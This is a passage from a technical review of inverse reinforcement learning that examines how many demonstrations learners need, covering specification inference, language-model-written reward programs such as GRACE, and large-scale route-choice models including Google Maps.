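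Practice helps because it shows the learner the consequences of its own mistakes, which behavioural cloning does not do. Suppose a cloned policy has a 1% chance of a mistake at each of 15 steps, and after a mistake it enters unfamiliar states and loses one unit of reward at every step from then on. The expected loss is at most 0.01 × (15 + 14 + … + 1) = 1.2. If the policy could recover after one step, the loss would be 0.01 × 15 = 0.15. The first loss grows with the square of the horizon, a problem known as compounding errors, while the second grows linearly.

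Practice can take many attempts, though. With two actions at each of 15 steps, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences, and if only one earns a reward, a learner acting at random from the start needs 32,768 attempts on average to find it. If a simulator can place the learner in states from the expert's demonstration, it needs only about 30, because it can try both actions in the expert's last state, then in the one before it, and so on.

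*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tested such resets on simulated walking robots. It used 50 expert state-action pairs for a four-legged robot called Ant, 100 for a humanoid and 600 for a one-legged hopper, all less than one full episode. An earlier draft, *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*, used 100 expert pairs each for Ant and the humanoid. It plots learning over as many as 500,000 environment steps, which is up to 5,000 practice steps for each of those expert pairs.

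These results show that part of one demonstration can be enough for a learner that can practise at length. They don't show how performance varies with the number of demonstrations, because Espinosa-Dice and colleagues chose the smallest amount of demonstration data that let the standard method learn at all. They measured the total true reward that the robot earned, not the accuracy of the learned reward. Walking is a favourable task, since a gait repeats and a short recording may contain most of what the robot has to do.

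### Adding suboptimal data

When expert data are scarce, recordings from worse policies may be plentiful. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use these recordings only to decide where the learner practises, never to train the reward. They note in their draft that a reward trained on such recordings might treat the worse policies' mistakes as desirable.

This division is visible in their bound. With N expert pairs, the part of the loss that comes from limited expert data is of order

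H · √(ln(|R|/δ) / N),

where |R| is the number of candidate rewards. The number of suboptimal pairs doesn't appear in it, so no amount of extra practice data makes up for missing expert data in the guarantee. The form of the reward matters through |R|, as in the earlier bounds. With 16 levels per number and δ = 5%, a table of 64 tiles requires about 13 times as many expert pairs as four colour weights.

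Suboptimal data can reduce another part of the bound, which depends on how well the learner practises. Let C be the largest ratio between how often a good policy visits a state and how often the suboptimal data do. With M suboptimal pairs, the bound improves if

C · (1 + √(K/(N + M))) < 1 + √(K/N),

where K is the logarithm of the number of candidate policies and rewards, divided by δ inside the logarithm. With K = 100, N = 100 and M = 10,000, C must be below about 1.8. The suboptimal data would thus have to visit each state at least 55% as often as the good policy does, which is a demanding condition.

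For the tests on walking robots, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues generated suboptimal data by having the expert take a random action with a probability of 25% at each step for Ant and 5% for the other two. They assumed that the robots couldn't be placed in arbitrary states, so a cloned policy controlled the robot for a random number of steps before the learner took over. The better the cloned policy performed, the more this helped. On the humanoid, the cloned policy was poor and the suboptimal data didn't observably help. The draft had reported a gain on the humanoid with random actions 25% of the time, so the benefit there seems to depend on details of the set-up.

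### When the learner can't copy the expert

More demonstrations may not help if the learner physically cannot do what the expert does. In one test by Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, the expert reached the end of a small maze along one corridor, and a barrier then blocked that corridor for the learner. All the IRL methods had 100,000 expert pairs. The only one that solved the maze trained the learner from states on the other route. Those states came from a policy already trained on the blocked maze, so they traced out a solution and gave the learner a lot of help.

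Espinosa-Dice and colleagues gave the reward network only the robot's horizontal position in the maze, because the expert and the learner had to differ in vertical position. A network that received both coordinates could have rewarded the robot for being in the expert's corridor, which the learner couldn't use. The less detailed reward was more useful in the changed maze, but the designers had to know which input to remove.

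A learner whose policies don't include the expert's may still need little expert data. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a method that finds nearly the best policy available to the learner, using a number of expert pairs that grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. The 64-tile grid has 4⁶⁴, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, deterministic policies, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 89. However, the method requires knowing the transition probabilities and comparing every pair of policies, which is impossible in practice. They also cite a lower bound for this setting. On some problems, any algorithm needs a number of queries that grows as 2ᴴ, either to the expert or to the environment, even if the expert reveals how good each action is.

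Demonstrations that cover fewer of the expert's states are sometimes better for practice. In a larger maze, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues split the demonstrations into runs shorter than 500 steps and longer ones. Practising from states in the short runs worked about as well as using the full dataset, while practising from the long runs failed. The short runs covered less of the maze, but more of their states were near the goals.

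## Experiments that recover specifications and reward programs

The claim that a handful of demonstrations can teach a task rule comes mainly from experiments on small tasks, often with fewer than a dozen demonstrations. The learners also received other information, such as which colours matter or a list of possible rules, so they only had to infer the rest from the demonstrations.

### The drying rule from five demonstrations

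In 2018, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested their method on the coloured grid. The robot started with the requirements to recharge and avoid lava, and had to learn the drying rule from five demonstrations by a human operator. Each of the 930 candidates added one formula to these requirements. Some formulas were odd, such as one that requires the robot to be wet before it enters lava. That formula adds nothing because the robot must avoid lava anyway, so the list probably contains fewer than 930 distinct tasks.

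The search used known implications between formulas, so it had to calculate the random satisfaction rate of only 172 candidates, at about 0.4 seconds each. It took about 95 seconds in total and returned exactly the drying rule.

The choice of runs mattered more here than their number. Copying each demonstration ten times would not change the ranking of the candidates. But if all five runs had avoided water, the search would have ranked another candidate, "never touch water", higher, so at least one run must have crossed water. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues didn't test other numbers of demonstrations or randomly drawn runs. Five suitable runs can therefore be enough, but the experiment doesn't measure how many an ordinary expert would have to provide.

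The same paper contains the example from the first section, in which a maximum-entropy reward led a robot into lava after one charging tile was removed. A robot that follows the learned specification avoids lava on the changed grid too, because no reward elsewhere can make up for touching it. But the robot didn't learn this from the five demonstrations, since "avoid lava" was one of the requirements it started with. The example supports writing a requirement as a strict rule, but it doesn't show that such a rule takes fewer demonstrations to learn.

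### An automaton from one or two demonstrations

A list of 930 formulas is a strong hint, because it contains the right answer and leaves out anything complicated. The 2021 algorithm, DISS, instead searches all finite automata over the four colours. It builds on *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019), which introduced a faster way to calculate how probable a set of demonstrations is under a given task. Its running time grows polynomially with episode length, while that of the obvious method grows exponentially.

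DISS repeats four steps:

1. It guesses a task by picking a small automaton that agrees with its current collection of labelled runs, which is empty at the start.
2. It calculates how a noisy expert with that task would act, and from this how surprising the demonstrations are. The surprise of a demonstration is −ln of its probability.
3. It looks for a step in the demonstrations where changing the value of the alternatives would reduce the surprise, and generates a run that departs from the demonstration at that step.
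4. It flips the label of this run. If the guessed task accepts the run, DISS marks it as a failure, and if the task rejects it, DISS marks it as a success. It adds the run to the collection and guesses again.

Suppose the current guess is "reach a charger and avoid lava", and the demonstration shows a wet robot that detours to a brown tile. If the detour has a probability of 25% under this guess, the surprise at that step is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The surprise would be lower if the direct route were less attractive, so DISS marks a run along the direct route as a failure. The next automaton has to reject that run, and one of the smallest automata that do so contains the drying rule. If it raises the detour's probability to 90%, the surprise falls to 0.11.

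Some of the guessed labels will be wrong, so DISS can reject a new guess. For the same reason, it returns every ten rounds to one of the better guesses so far, as scored by the sum of surprise and description length from the theory section.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ran two tests on an 8×8 grid where wind pushes the robot down a tile with probability 1/32. In the first test, DISS received two complete, unlabelled runs. The robot went straight to a charger in one run, and in the other it slipped into water, dried off and then charged. The second test specified in advance that the robot had to recharge and avoid lava, and DISS received only the run through water, cut off before the robot reached the charger.

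DISS found an automaton with the drying rule in both tests. With the single run, it found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. With the two runs, the score improved most at round 15, when DISS found the rule that touching lava means permanent failure.

The researchers compared DISS with two other ways of searching. One went through automata in order of description length and could skip those that reject the demonstrations. The other relabelled runs as DISS does but chose the point of departure at random. Both found less probable automata than DISS in the same number of rounds. The differences in running time were smaller:

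| Search method | Two complete runs | One unfinished run |
|---|---|---|
| DISS | 542 seconds | 353 seconds |
| By description length | 617 seconds | 820 seconds |
| Random departure points | 764 seconds | 464 seconds |

All three methods had the same demonstrations, so this comparison is about the speed of the search and not about the amount of data.

DISS also had help from preprocessing. The researchers removed plain tiles from the labelled runs and merged repeated colours, so "blue, blue, plain, brown" became "blue, brown". The search with random departure points needed these simplifications, so the researchers applied them throughout. As a result, a labelled run with two brown tiles in a row looks the same as a run with one, and the labelled runs provide little evidence for automata that count tiles. The search would have trouble with the stricter task from the theory section, in which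 a wet robot has to visit two brown tiles.

Even with this help, the automata that DISS found differed from the true one in which runs they accepted after the robot had visited one kind of tile. On this grid, reaching such a tile effectively ended the run within the 15-step planning horizon, so the demonstrations contained almost no evidence about what should happen next. Some of the competing automata had identical scores. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues regard this as a basic limitation of demonstrations, which can't distinguish two tasks that produce nearly the same behaviour in the available environment.

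The wet run was also unusually informative. The robot entered the water only because the wind pushed it there. If an expert's route risks this at one step per episode, one run in 32 will show the slip on average, and it takes 95 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Two demonstrations were enough because one of them was this rare run, the kind a teacher in the machine-teaching experiments would have picked.

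### Ordering rules from a dinner table

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, tested a specification learner on recordings of people, which contain habits that are not part of the task. The learner assumes that a task combines three kinds of clause, which require that something always holds, that a subtask gets done, or that one subtask comes before another. The user supplies the lists of possible constraints and subtasks, along with the yes-or-no facts that the clauses refer to, such as whether the fork is in its place.

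The learner doesn't need to know how the environment works, because it in effect assumes that random behaviour would satisfy any clause half the time. Each demonstration that satisfies a formula therefore doubles that formula's likelihood once for every clause in the formula. Shah and colleagues also tried giving the same likelihood to every formula that accepts a demonstration, but this favoured simple formulas that captured little about the task.

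In simulation, an agent visited up to five points of interest and avoided five threats, whose positions changed in every demonstration. With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula ranked first when the agent could visit the points in any order, and among the top five when three of the points had a fixed order and the other two could be visited at any time.

Ten demonstrations are enough here, probably because few pairs of points keep the same order in all ten by chance. If the agent's order is random, two given points come in the same order in all n demonstrations with probability 2/2ⁿ. Five points form ten pairs, so on average about 0.6 pairs keep the same order by chance across five demonstrations, and only 0.02 across ten.

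When the agent had to visit four points in a fixed sequence, the number of demonstrations needed depended on the designer's prior. A prior that favours long, branching orders came closer to the true specification with few demonstrations but still hadn't recovered every ordering after 30. A prior over sets of separate chains started further away but recovered the exact specification with more data.

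For the real task, six people set a dinner table with up to eight pieces, and Shah and colleagues recorded 71 demonstrations by motion capture. The true rules were to keep both wrists away from a centrepiece, to place every piece the meal required, and to put down the large plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order. With the chain prior, the true specification was among the top five for every number of demonstrations they tried. With the branching prior, the learner added orderings that weren't part of the task.

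With all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula contained one extra rule, that the fork must come before the spoon. People had broken this rule in only four demonstrations. Shah and colleagues had designed the likelihood so that one violation cancels four satisfying demonstrations, so the four violations cancelled only 16 of the 67 demonstrations in which the fork came first. A random sample of ten of the 71 demonstrations would have a 54% chance of containing no violations.

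More demonstrations from the same people wouldn't fix this error as long as the habit persists. In the simulation, the agent has no preferred order, so an order that appears by chance soon disappears. At the dinner table, the learner can't distinguish a strong preference from a requirement, and it becomes more confident in the extra rule as the data grows.

Shah and colleagues also tried an existing method for learning temporal formulas on the simulated tasks. With three clauses, it finished in 33 minutes but found none of the required temporal patterns. With five or ten clauses, it hadn't finished after 24 hours.

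### Automata built from sub-goals

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, infer the subtasks from the demonstrations. Their method clusters object positions that recur across demonstrations and treats each cluster as a sub-goal. It then rewrites each demonstration as a sequence of completed sub-goals. Each state of the automaton is the set of sub-goals completed so far, and the probability of each transition is its frequency in the demonstrations.

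In the main example, a person built two stacks of two blocks. Each bottom block had to be placed before the block on top of it, which left six valid orders. The method learned an automaton from nine demonstrations, and the automaton contained all six orders. The robot normally followed the most common order, but when one of the blocks disappeared from view, it switched to another order that the automaton allowed.

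The automaton can accept orders that nobody demonstrated because it is built on the assumption that the next step depends only on which sub-goals are complete. If one stack has block A below B and the other has C below D, the four runs ABCD, CDAB, ACBD and CADB contain every transition in the automaton, so it also accepts ACDB and CABD. A learner without this assumption would need to see all six orders.

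The same assumption prevents the method from learning the drying rule. After the robot has visited a blue tile and a brown tile, the automaton is in the same state whichever came first. It therefore allows the robot to charge in both cases or in neither.

Baert and colleagues compared their method with a solver that looks for automata consistent with the demonstrations and with a method that learns temporal formulas from successes only. The solver ran out of time on tasks with more than three sub-goals, and the formula learner failed to find the right specification even for simple tasks. Both baselines received demonstrations that Baert and colleagues' method had already converted into sub-goals. Baert and colleagues measured how computing time changes with the number of demonstrations but didn't measure how accuracy changes, so the experiment doesn't show whether fewer than nine demonstrations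 would have been enough.

### Reward programs written by a language model

A reward program can combine the memory of an automaton with the numerical rewards of a feature-based method. Searching the space of possible programs seemed impractical until language models could write plausible ones. In *Eureka* (2023), an early system of this kind, a language model wrote reward code and revised it after seeing summaries of training. Its revisions relied on the true reward, which isn't available in IRL.

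*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) replaced the true reward with demonstrations. A language model reads some of the demonstrations and writes several reward functions in Python. A good function should give high values to the expert's states and low values to states from other runs, such as those of an untrained agent. An evolutionary search then improves the functions over up to 100 rounds. In each round, the model receives the code of a promising function and states that the function scored wrongly, and writes a corrected version. In some tests, GRACE also trains an agent on the best function and adds the agent's runs to the negative examples, so that the next version can correct loopholes.

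The main test used 20 tasks from BabyAI, a set of simulated grid rooms with instructions such as "go to the red ball". The demonstrations came from a program that solves the tasks optimally. With eight demonstrations and eight runs of an untrained agent per task, GRACE found functions that correctly separated expert from untrained runs in held-out data. The held-out data contained several hundred runs of each kind per task. Even one demonstration gave better results than chance.

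Sapora and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards for ten million steps. They compared these agents with one trained on the true reward and one trained with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a standard method that uses a neural-network reward. GAIL had 2,000 demonstrations per task. The table gives success rates.

| Task | True reward | GRACE, 8 demonstrations | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations |
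|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 20 single tasks | 68% | 71% | 47% |
| One reward for many tasks | 95% | 92% | 31% |
| New: open the door that matches the key | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| New: place an object between two others | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| New: swap two balls between rooms | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GRACE did better than GAIL on 16 of the 20 tasks and equally well on the other four. It sometimes did better than the true reward, which is given only on success, because GRACE's programs also give partial credit for getting closer. With eight demonstrations, GAIL's success rate was close to zero on most tasks.

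This is the most direct comparison between reward programs and neural rewards, but the ratio of 2,000 to 8 demonstrations doesn't isolate the effect of writing the reward as code. GRACE's programs received each room as a table of object and colour codes, while GAIL's network received images and so also had to learn what a ball looks like. Sapora and colleagues report no results for GAIL between 8 and 2,000 demonstrations, so it isn't clear how many it needed to reach its final performance.

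The perfect scores on held-out runs are also weaker evidence than they appear. An untrained agent rarely comes close to success, so a program can reject its runs without capturing the whole task. In a task that required opening two doors in a given order, GRACE often wrote a reward that ignored the order. In the task with the two balls, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls anywhere. Correct demonstrations can't rule out such a reward, just as they can't rule out a specification that is too weak. Sapora and colleagues note that adding one relevant failed run, such as one that opens the doors in the wrong order, easily fixes the error.

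GRACE learned rewards for three tasks in a phone's clock app from 12 demonstrations of setting a timer, eight each of starting and pausing a stopwatch, and about 800 negative runs from other apps. The learned reward again separated expert from negative runs perfectly on the held-out data. But Sapora and colleagues held back only a fifth of the data, so the test contained about six expert runs. Many of the negative runs must also have been easy to recognise because they didn't involve a clock.

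### How far pretraining replaces demonstrations

Sapora and colleagues attribute GRACE's small data requirement to what the language model already knows, and a rough calculation supports them. GRACE's settings allow about 2,000 programs per search. If these were arbitrary programs fixed before the search began, the learner would need 207 demonstrations to be 95% sure that every program that passes them all misjudges at most 5% of expert runs, because 2,000 × 0.95ⁿ first falls below 0.05 at n = 207. Eight demonstrations would be far too few to select reliably among such programs. Most of the programs must therefore have been reasonable to begin with, or the test must have been easy, and both are probably true.

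Instructions provide information too. The programs printed by Sapora and colleagues read the instruction that comes with each run. One searches the text for the name and colour of the target object, and another extracts the length of the requested timer. Sapora and colleagues say that GRACE needs no description of the task, and they gave it no description of the environment in these tests, but with the instructions available, the demonstrations mainly have to show how the words relate to the codes in the data. The same was true in the experiments by Hwang and colleagues on masking irrelevant inputs.

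Some systems use no demonstrations. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) had language models write reward code from a text description of a system and its goal. They found that the average candidate fails, so a user has to run the method several times and keep the best result. *PROF* (2025), a method for imitation from a fixed dataset, also begins with reward functions written from a description of the environment, then ranks them and revises the best. In both cases, pretraining yields a set of plausible rewards, but choosing among them requires another source of information. A few demonstrations can be enough if the set already contains the right reward.

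Pretraining is less useful to GRACE on simulated walking robots, because their state is a list of unlabelled numbers in which the language model can't recognise objects such as a ball or a door. GRACE generated code that compares the averages and spreads of these numbers in expert runs with those in other runs. It added new runs from its own agent ten times and called the language model about 2,000 times per task.

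On three of the four robots, GRACE's average return was similar to that of GAIL with 200 demonstrations. On the humanoid, whose state takes the most numbers to describe, GRACE reached about 5,800 to 5,900 and GAIL about 6,500. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the model struggles to reason about long arrays of numbers as text. They don't report how many demonstrations GRACE received in these tests, so the results don't show how many it needs.

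The program that GRACE wrote for the one-legged hopper is in effect a feature-based reward. It adds up 12 simple quantities, such as how far one reading is above zero, with weights that the language model chose. People can read the program and find mistakes in it. For example, according to its comments, it gives a bonus when either of the first two readings is negative, but the code multiplies the negative reading by two and adds the result, which lowers the reward. An agent trained on GRACE's rewards for this robot still came close to the return of one trained on the true reward.

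The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes ELEMENTAL, a system in which a pretrained model writes the feature functions and IRL is used to construct the reward from them. The survey warns that rewards written as code can be exact and still wrong when the available variables miss something important about the task. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that researchers have also generated reward functions from video demonstrations.

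### What the learners had besides demonstrations

The table shows what each learner started with.

| Experiment | Demonstrations | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Drying rule, 2018 | 5 | The four colours, the transition probabilities, two of the three requirements and a list of 930 rules |
| Drying rule, DISS | 1 unfinished | The four colours, the transition probabilities, two of the three requirements, simplified runs and a preference for short automata |
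| Whole task, DISS | 2 | The same, but without the two requirements |
| Dinner table | Up to 71 | Yes-or-no facts about each piece, which pieces each meal requires, and three types of clause |
| Block stacking | 9 | The positions of the blocks, the groups of features that can define a sub-goal, and a working robot controller |
| BabyAI, GRACE | 8 per task | Object and colour codes, instructions, eight negative runs per task and a pretrained language model |

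Information given to the learner in advance replaces demonstrations to different degrees. Knowing the transition probabilities lets the learner work out what a robot acting at random would do, so it can treat "the robot never charged while wet" as evidence. In the dinner-table experiment, the clause types reduce the problem to at most 37 decisions: one about the centrepiece, eight about which pieces to place, and 28 about the order of each pair of pieces.

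Given the same information, a feature-based reward might not need more demonstrations. Suppose the learner has three features that record whether, over a whole run on the grid, the robot touched lava, reached a charger, and ever charged while wet. A perfect expert's run has the values 0, 1 and 0. Abbeel and Ng's method looks for a policy with the same average feature values, so one demonstration would be enough to meet all three requirements. The method would also avoid the lava on the changed grid if it matched these averages again there, instead of reusing a reward and discount factor from the old grid.

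The 2018 method has the advantage of building the condition "charged while wet" from the four colours and a grammar, so nobody had to supply it as a feature. A feature-based learner given every formula in the grammar as a separate feature could still match a perfect expert after one demonstration, but it would also copy incidental behaviour from that demonstration, such as staying dry throughout. A specification learner has to identify which of these regularities are part of the task, and it relies on suitable demonstrations and a good prior to do so.

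Assuming that rules are strict can save data when behaviour varies. For the dinner table, a feature-based learner could record how often people satisfy each of the 37 possible clauses. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating all 37 frequencies to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 365 demonstrations. A learner that assumes each clause is either a rule or irrelevant can learn from far fewer, as it did from ten in the simulated tasks. But the same assumption led the learner to mistake a habit of placing the fork before the spoon for a rule. A feature-based learner would have recorded that the fork came first in 94% of runs and could have reproduced the habit without treating it as a rule.

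A direct test of the few-demonstrations claim would give a specification learner and a feature-based learner the same predicates and demonstrations, and none of these experiments does so. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) reports that its method for learning reward machines compares favourably with one that learns only yes-or-no specifications. Both forms have memory, so the comparison doesn't show how either would perform against a weighted sum of features.

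A compact form doesn't guarantee that a few demonstrations will be enough either. In the simulated block-stacking task from the theory section, Shehab and colleagues needed a million demonstrations to single out a three-node reward machine. DISS found an automaton for the drying rule from one unfinished run, but that run showed the decisive behaviour.

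## Evidence from recorded driving and route choice

Recorded trips let researchers fit a reward to the behaviour of thousands or millions of drivers. Each road segment is a state, each permitted move onto another segment is an action, and each trip is a demonstration. A map shows where each turn leads, so the learner doesn't need environment samples to learn this. But nobody knows the drivers' true reward, so researchers judge a learned reward by how well it predicts held-out trips.

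### Taxi routes from 22 road features

Ziebart and colleagues tested their maximum-entropy method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. After discarding trips that were too short, circular or noisy, they trained on about 1,850 trips and tested on 7,403. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, but the reward had only 22 features, such as miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns.

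If a trip crosses about 100 segments, the training trips contain 185,000 segment visits, so at least 115,000 segments never appear in them. If each segment had its own reward, the training trips would provide no direct evidence about the rewards for those segments. The 22 shared weights apply to every segment, and there were about 84 training trips for each weight. The predicted route shared at least 90% of its distance with the real one on 53.0% of the test trips, compared with 43.1% for the fastest route.

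In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) then gave each segment its own feature and penalised large weights to prevent overfitting. They also added the time of day and traffic reports, and trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%. The share of good matches rose to 61.0%, while the fastest route scored 44.0%, almost the same as before. But they made all these changes at once and didn't test the segment features separately, so the gain can't be attributed to any one change.

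The same paper compares its reward-based model with a method that tabulates actions, predicting each turn from what drivers had done at the same junction on the way to the same part of the city. The tabular method was right 85.8% of the time when it ignored the destination. Its accuracy fell to 73.1% with the map divided into 10,000 destination cells, and to 59.3% with four million, because few past trips matched both the junction and the cell. The reward-based model reached 91.0% even without the time of day and traffic reports. A reward for a road applies to every destination, so even a per-state reward needs fewer parameters than a table of actions for every destination.

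### A separate number for every turn

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) had enough data to try a reward with hundreds of millions of parameters. Their road network has 200 million segments. They trained on 110 million trips that users made with navigation on, and the average car trip crossed about 100 segments.

"Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps" compares three rewards: a weighted sum of road features, a small neural network, and a separate number for every permitted move from one road segment to the next. Worldwide, these have 3,900, 144,000 and 360 million parameters respectively. All three start from Google's existing route costs, which combine predicted travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The separate numbers start at zero, and a penalty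 on their absolute size discourages unnecessary changes. They are therefore corrections to a reward that already works fairly well, and the study doesn't show how well they would work without that starting point.

After every update to the reward, the learner must recompute which routes drivers would take. To reduce this computation, Barnes and colleagues assume that a driver chooses noisily among all routes for the next few moves and then follows the best route to the destination. If the driver chose noisily all the way to the destination, this would be the maximum-entropy model. With ten noisy moves, their model predicted slightly better than the maximum-entropy model and trained 70% faster.

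The table gives their results in nine metropolitan areas. A match means the predicted route is identical to the recorded one. Surprise is again −ln of a route's probability, here averaged over the recorded trips, so lower is better.

| Reward | Matches, cars | Matches, two-wheelers | Surprise, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% | 45.1% | not reported |
| Google's existing costs | 42.7% | 44.8% | not reported |
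| Weighted sum of features | 45.5% | 49.4% | 3.93 |
| Neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% | 3.59 |
| Existing costs plus a number per move | 49.3% | 54.1% | 26.75 |
| Neural network plus a number per move | 50.3% | 55.6% | 2.88 |

Adding the separate numbers to the neural network raised the match rate by 4.0 percentage points for cars and 5.6 for two-wheelers. Replacing the weighted sum with the network had added less than one point. With 360,000 trips in the test set, chance can't explain a four-point difference. Partial overlap improved less, from 69.6% to 70.9% for cars, which suggests that many of the corrected routes were already nearly right.

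The separate numbers did badly on surprise when used with only the existing costs. A surprise of 26.75 corresponds to a typical probability of about two in a trillion for the route a driver took, compared with 2% for the weighted sum. This is probably because the existing costs exaggerate the differences between routes. A weighted sum can shrink all these differences by changing a few weights, but separate numbers would have to be adjusted road by road. A model can therefore rank the right route first more often and still be far too confident when it is wrong. In the combined model, the network can set the overall scale while the separate numbers correct for local exceptions.

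Worldwide, the combined model raised the match rate for cars from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. Barnes and colleagues didn't compare the forms of reward at this scale. Google's own account of the work, *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023), also describes a 24% gain for two-wheelers as global, although their paper had no worldwide data for them. Barnes mentions successful live tests with users but gives no figures.

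### What the extra numbers learned

Many of the largest corrections fixed mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour. But the gate was almost never closed and drivers regularly used the road, so the learned correction cancelled the penalty. In Spokane, the map showed a road as drivable although flexible posts blocked it, so the model learned a large negative correction.

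In the maximum-entropy model, the correction to a move's reward depends on the difference between how often drivers make the move and how often the model predicts they will. Suppose the model predicts that 200 of 1,000 recorded trips between two districts will use a certain lane. The lane's reward rises if 600 trips use it and falls if none do, so a lane that nobody uses can still provide evidence. But if no recorded or predicted trip uses the lane, the correction is zero and the lane keeps whatever reward the shared features give it.

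Even 110 million trips provide limited data for estimating 360 million reward parameters, one for each possible move. At 100 segments per trip, they supply about 11 billion observed moves, or about 30 per parameter. Traffic is also uneven, and if a tenth of the possible moves carried nine-tenths of it, the other 324 million would average only about three observations each. The weighted sum, by comparison, has about 2.8 million observations per weight.

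Starting at zero should limit the damage on quiet roads, but Barnes and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for busy and quiet roads or vary the number of trips. The overall match rate barely reflects accuracy on quiet roads, since a road that appears in one trip in a million can affect only one test trip in a million. The separate numbers helped more for two-wheelers, which had a much smaller dataset. But two-wheeler trips also covered a smaller area and were on average less than a third as long, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having less data.

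The separate numbers also can't transfer to a new road or another city, which Barnes and colleagues give as one reason for not training on a small region and using the result everywhere. Shared features transfer imperfectly too, since the team's models trained in one region predicted routes less well in others.

### Cost maps for unfamiliar ground

A self-driving vehicle often needs a reward for ground it has never crossed. In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) trained neural networks to produce such a reward from laser scans. Over a year, 13 people drove a modified golf cart along footpaths and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes. Each scan became a 25-metre square map of 10,000 cells, which recorded the ground's height, how much it varied and whether the cell was visible to the laser. The networks turned these measurements into a reward for each cell.

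A neural network can learn that a certain pattern of heights is a kerb wherever it appears. A separate reward value for each cell of one map would be useless on the next map, because the cells would cover different ground.

The researchers cut more than 25,000 demonstrations, each about 15 metres long, from about 120 km of driving. That distance would yield only about 8,000 demonstrations without overlap, so many of them overlapped. The overlap gave the network views of the same place from different distances, which improved its performance. But the researchers split the demonstrations at random into training and test sets, so some test demonstrations probably covered ground that was also in the training set.

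Wulfmeier and colleagues compared three networks with a hand-designed cost function. They set each method's threshold so that it rejected every artificial path that ran into an obstacle, then measured what share of the safely driven paths it also rejected. The hand-designed function rejected 44%. The best network, which combined coarse and fine views of the map, rejected 21%, while a plainer network rejected 47% and one that used only the coarse view rejected all of them. The three networks learned from the same demonstrations, so the differences between them came from their design.

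The demonstrations could also compensate for a faulty sensor. When one laser scanner was tilted by about one degree, the hand-designed function marked obstacles that weren't there and rejected 97% of the driven paths. The best network, trained on the distorted scans, rejected 53%.

All three networks blurred the costs around obstacles. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain that people mostly drove along the middle of the path, so training concentrated on features of safe ground. More driving of the same kind wouldn't fill this gap in coverage. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest adding artificial examples of collisions. They didn't test how performance changed with the number of demonstrations.

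### Why good predictions don't reveal the reward

Disagreement between people limits how often a model can predict their exact route. For their companion paper, Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students to choose between seven routes for a familiar journey. Under each of six conditions, such as rush hour or snow, no route got more than eight votes. Recommending one route to everyone would therefore match at most 38% of the choices under any condition, even with perfect information about everyone's preferences. This makes match rates near 50% hard to judge without knowing how much drivers differ. The taxi and Google figures also aren't comparable with each other, because the taxi figure counts routes that overlap by 90% and the Google figure counts only identical routes.

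The drivers in Google's data were also using navigation. When they followed the app's directions, their trips may have reflected the app's existing route scoring as much as their own preferences. This could make that scoring look more accurate than it is, and a reward fitted to the trips could inherit some of its faults.

Even perfect predictions would leave much of a per-state reward undetermined. Suppose a one-way lane consists of two moves with no side turning between them. Rewards of −10 and −50 produce the same route choices as rewards of −50 and −10, because the total for driving through is −60 in both cases. If a side road later opens halfway along, the two reward functions can predict different routes.

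This is potential shaping again, with one free value for each segment. About 200 million of the reward's 360 million dimensions therefore remain free, no matter how many trips the learner sees or where they go. Google's model bans positive rewards, which limits how much shaping can change the reward. The penalty on corrections then determines which version is learned, based on the costs the learner started with.

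The same route can also have more than one explanation. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, describe a commuter who avoids a toll road. The commuter may dislike the price, have to drop a child at school or not know about the road, or the GPS record may have a gap. A flexible reward can fit the detour in each case, but the explanations imply different responses if the toll is abolished. Similarly, the correction for the blocked road in Spokane reflects the state of the road, not a preference, and would be wrong once someone removed the posts.

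Strict rules are hard to identify for the same reason. If no recorded trip uses a convenient road, either a ban or a strong dislike would explain why. Tran and colleagues note that separating preferences from constraints requires other information, such as the traffic regulations, trips with different purposes or examples of violations.

Their review cites the Google study as an example of large-scale inverse planning. It finds much less evidence on how learned rewards perform after real changes such as tolls and closures, or on a different road network. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) also notes that most learned models of route choice don't try to estimate the costs drivers perceive on each road. A stronger test would be to fit the reward before a road closes or a toll changes and then predict the routes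 drivers take afterwards.
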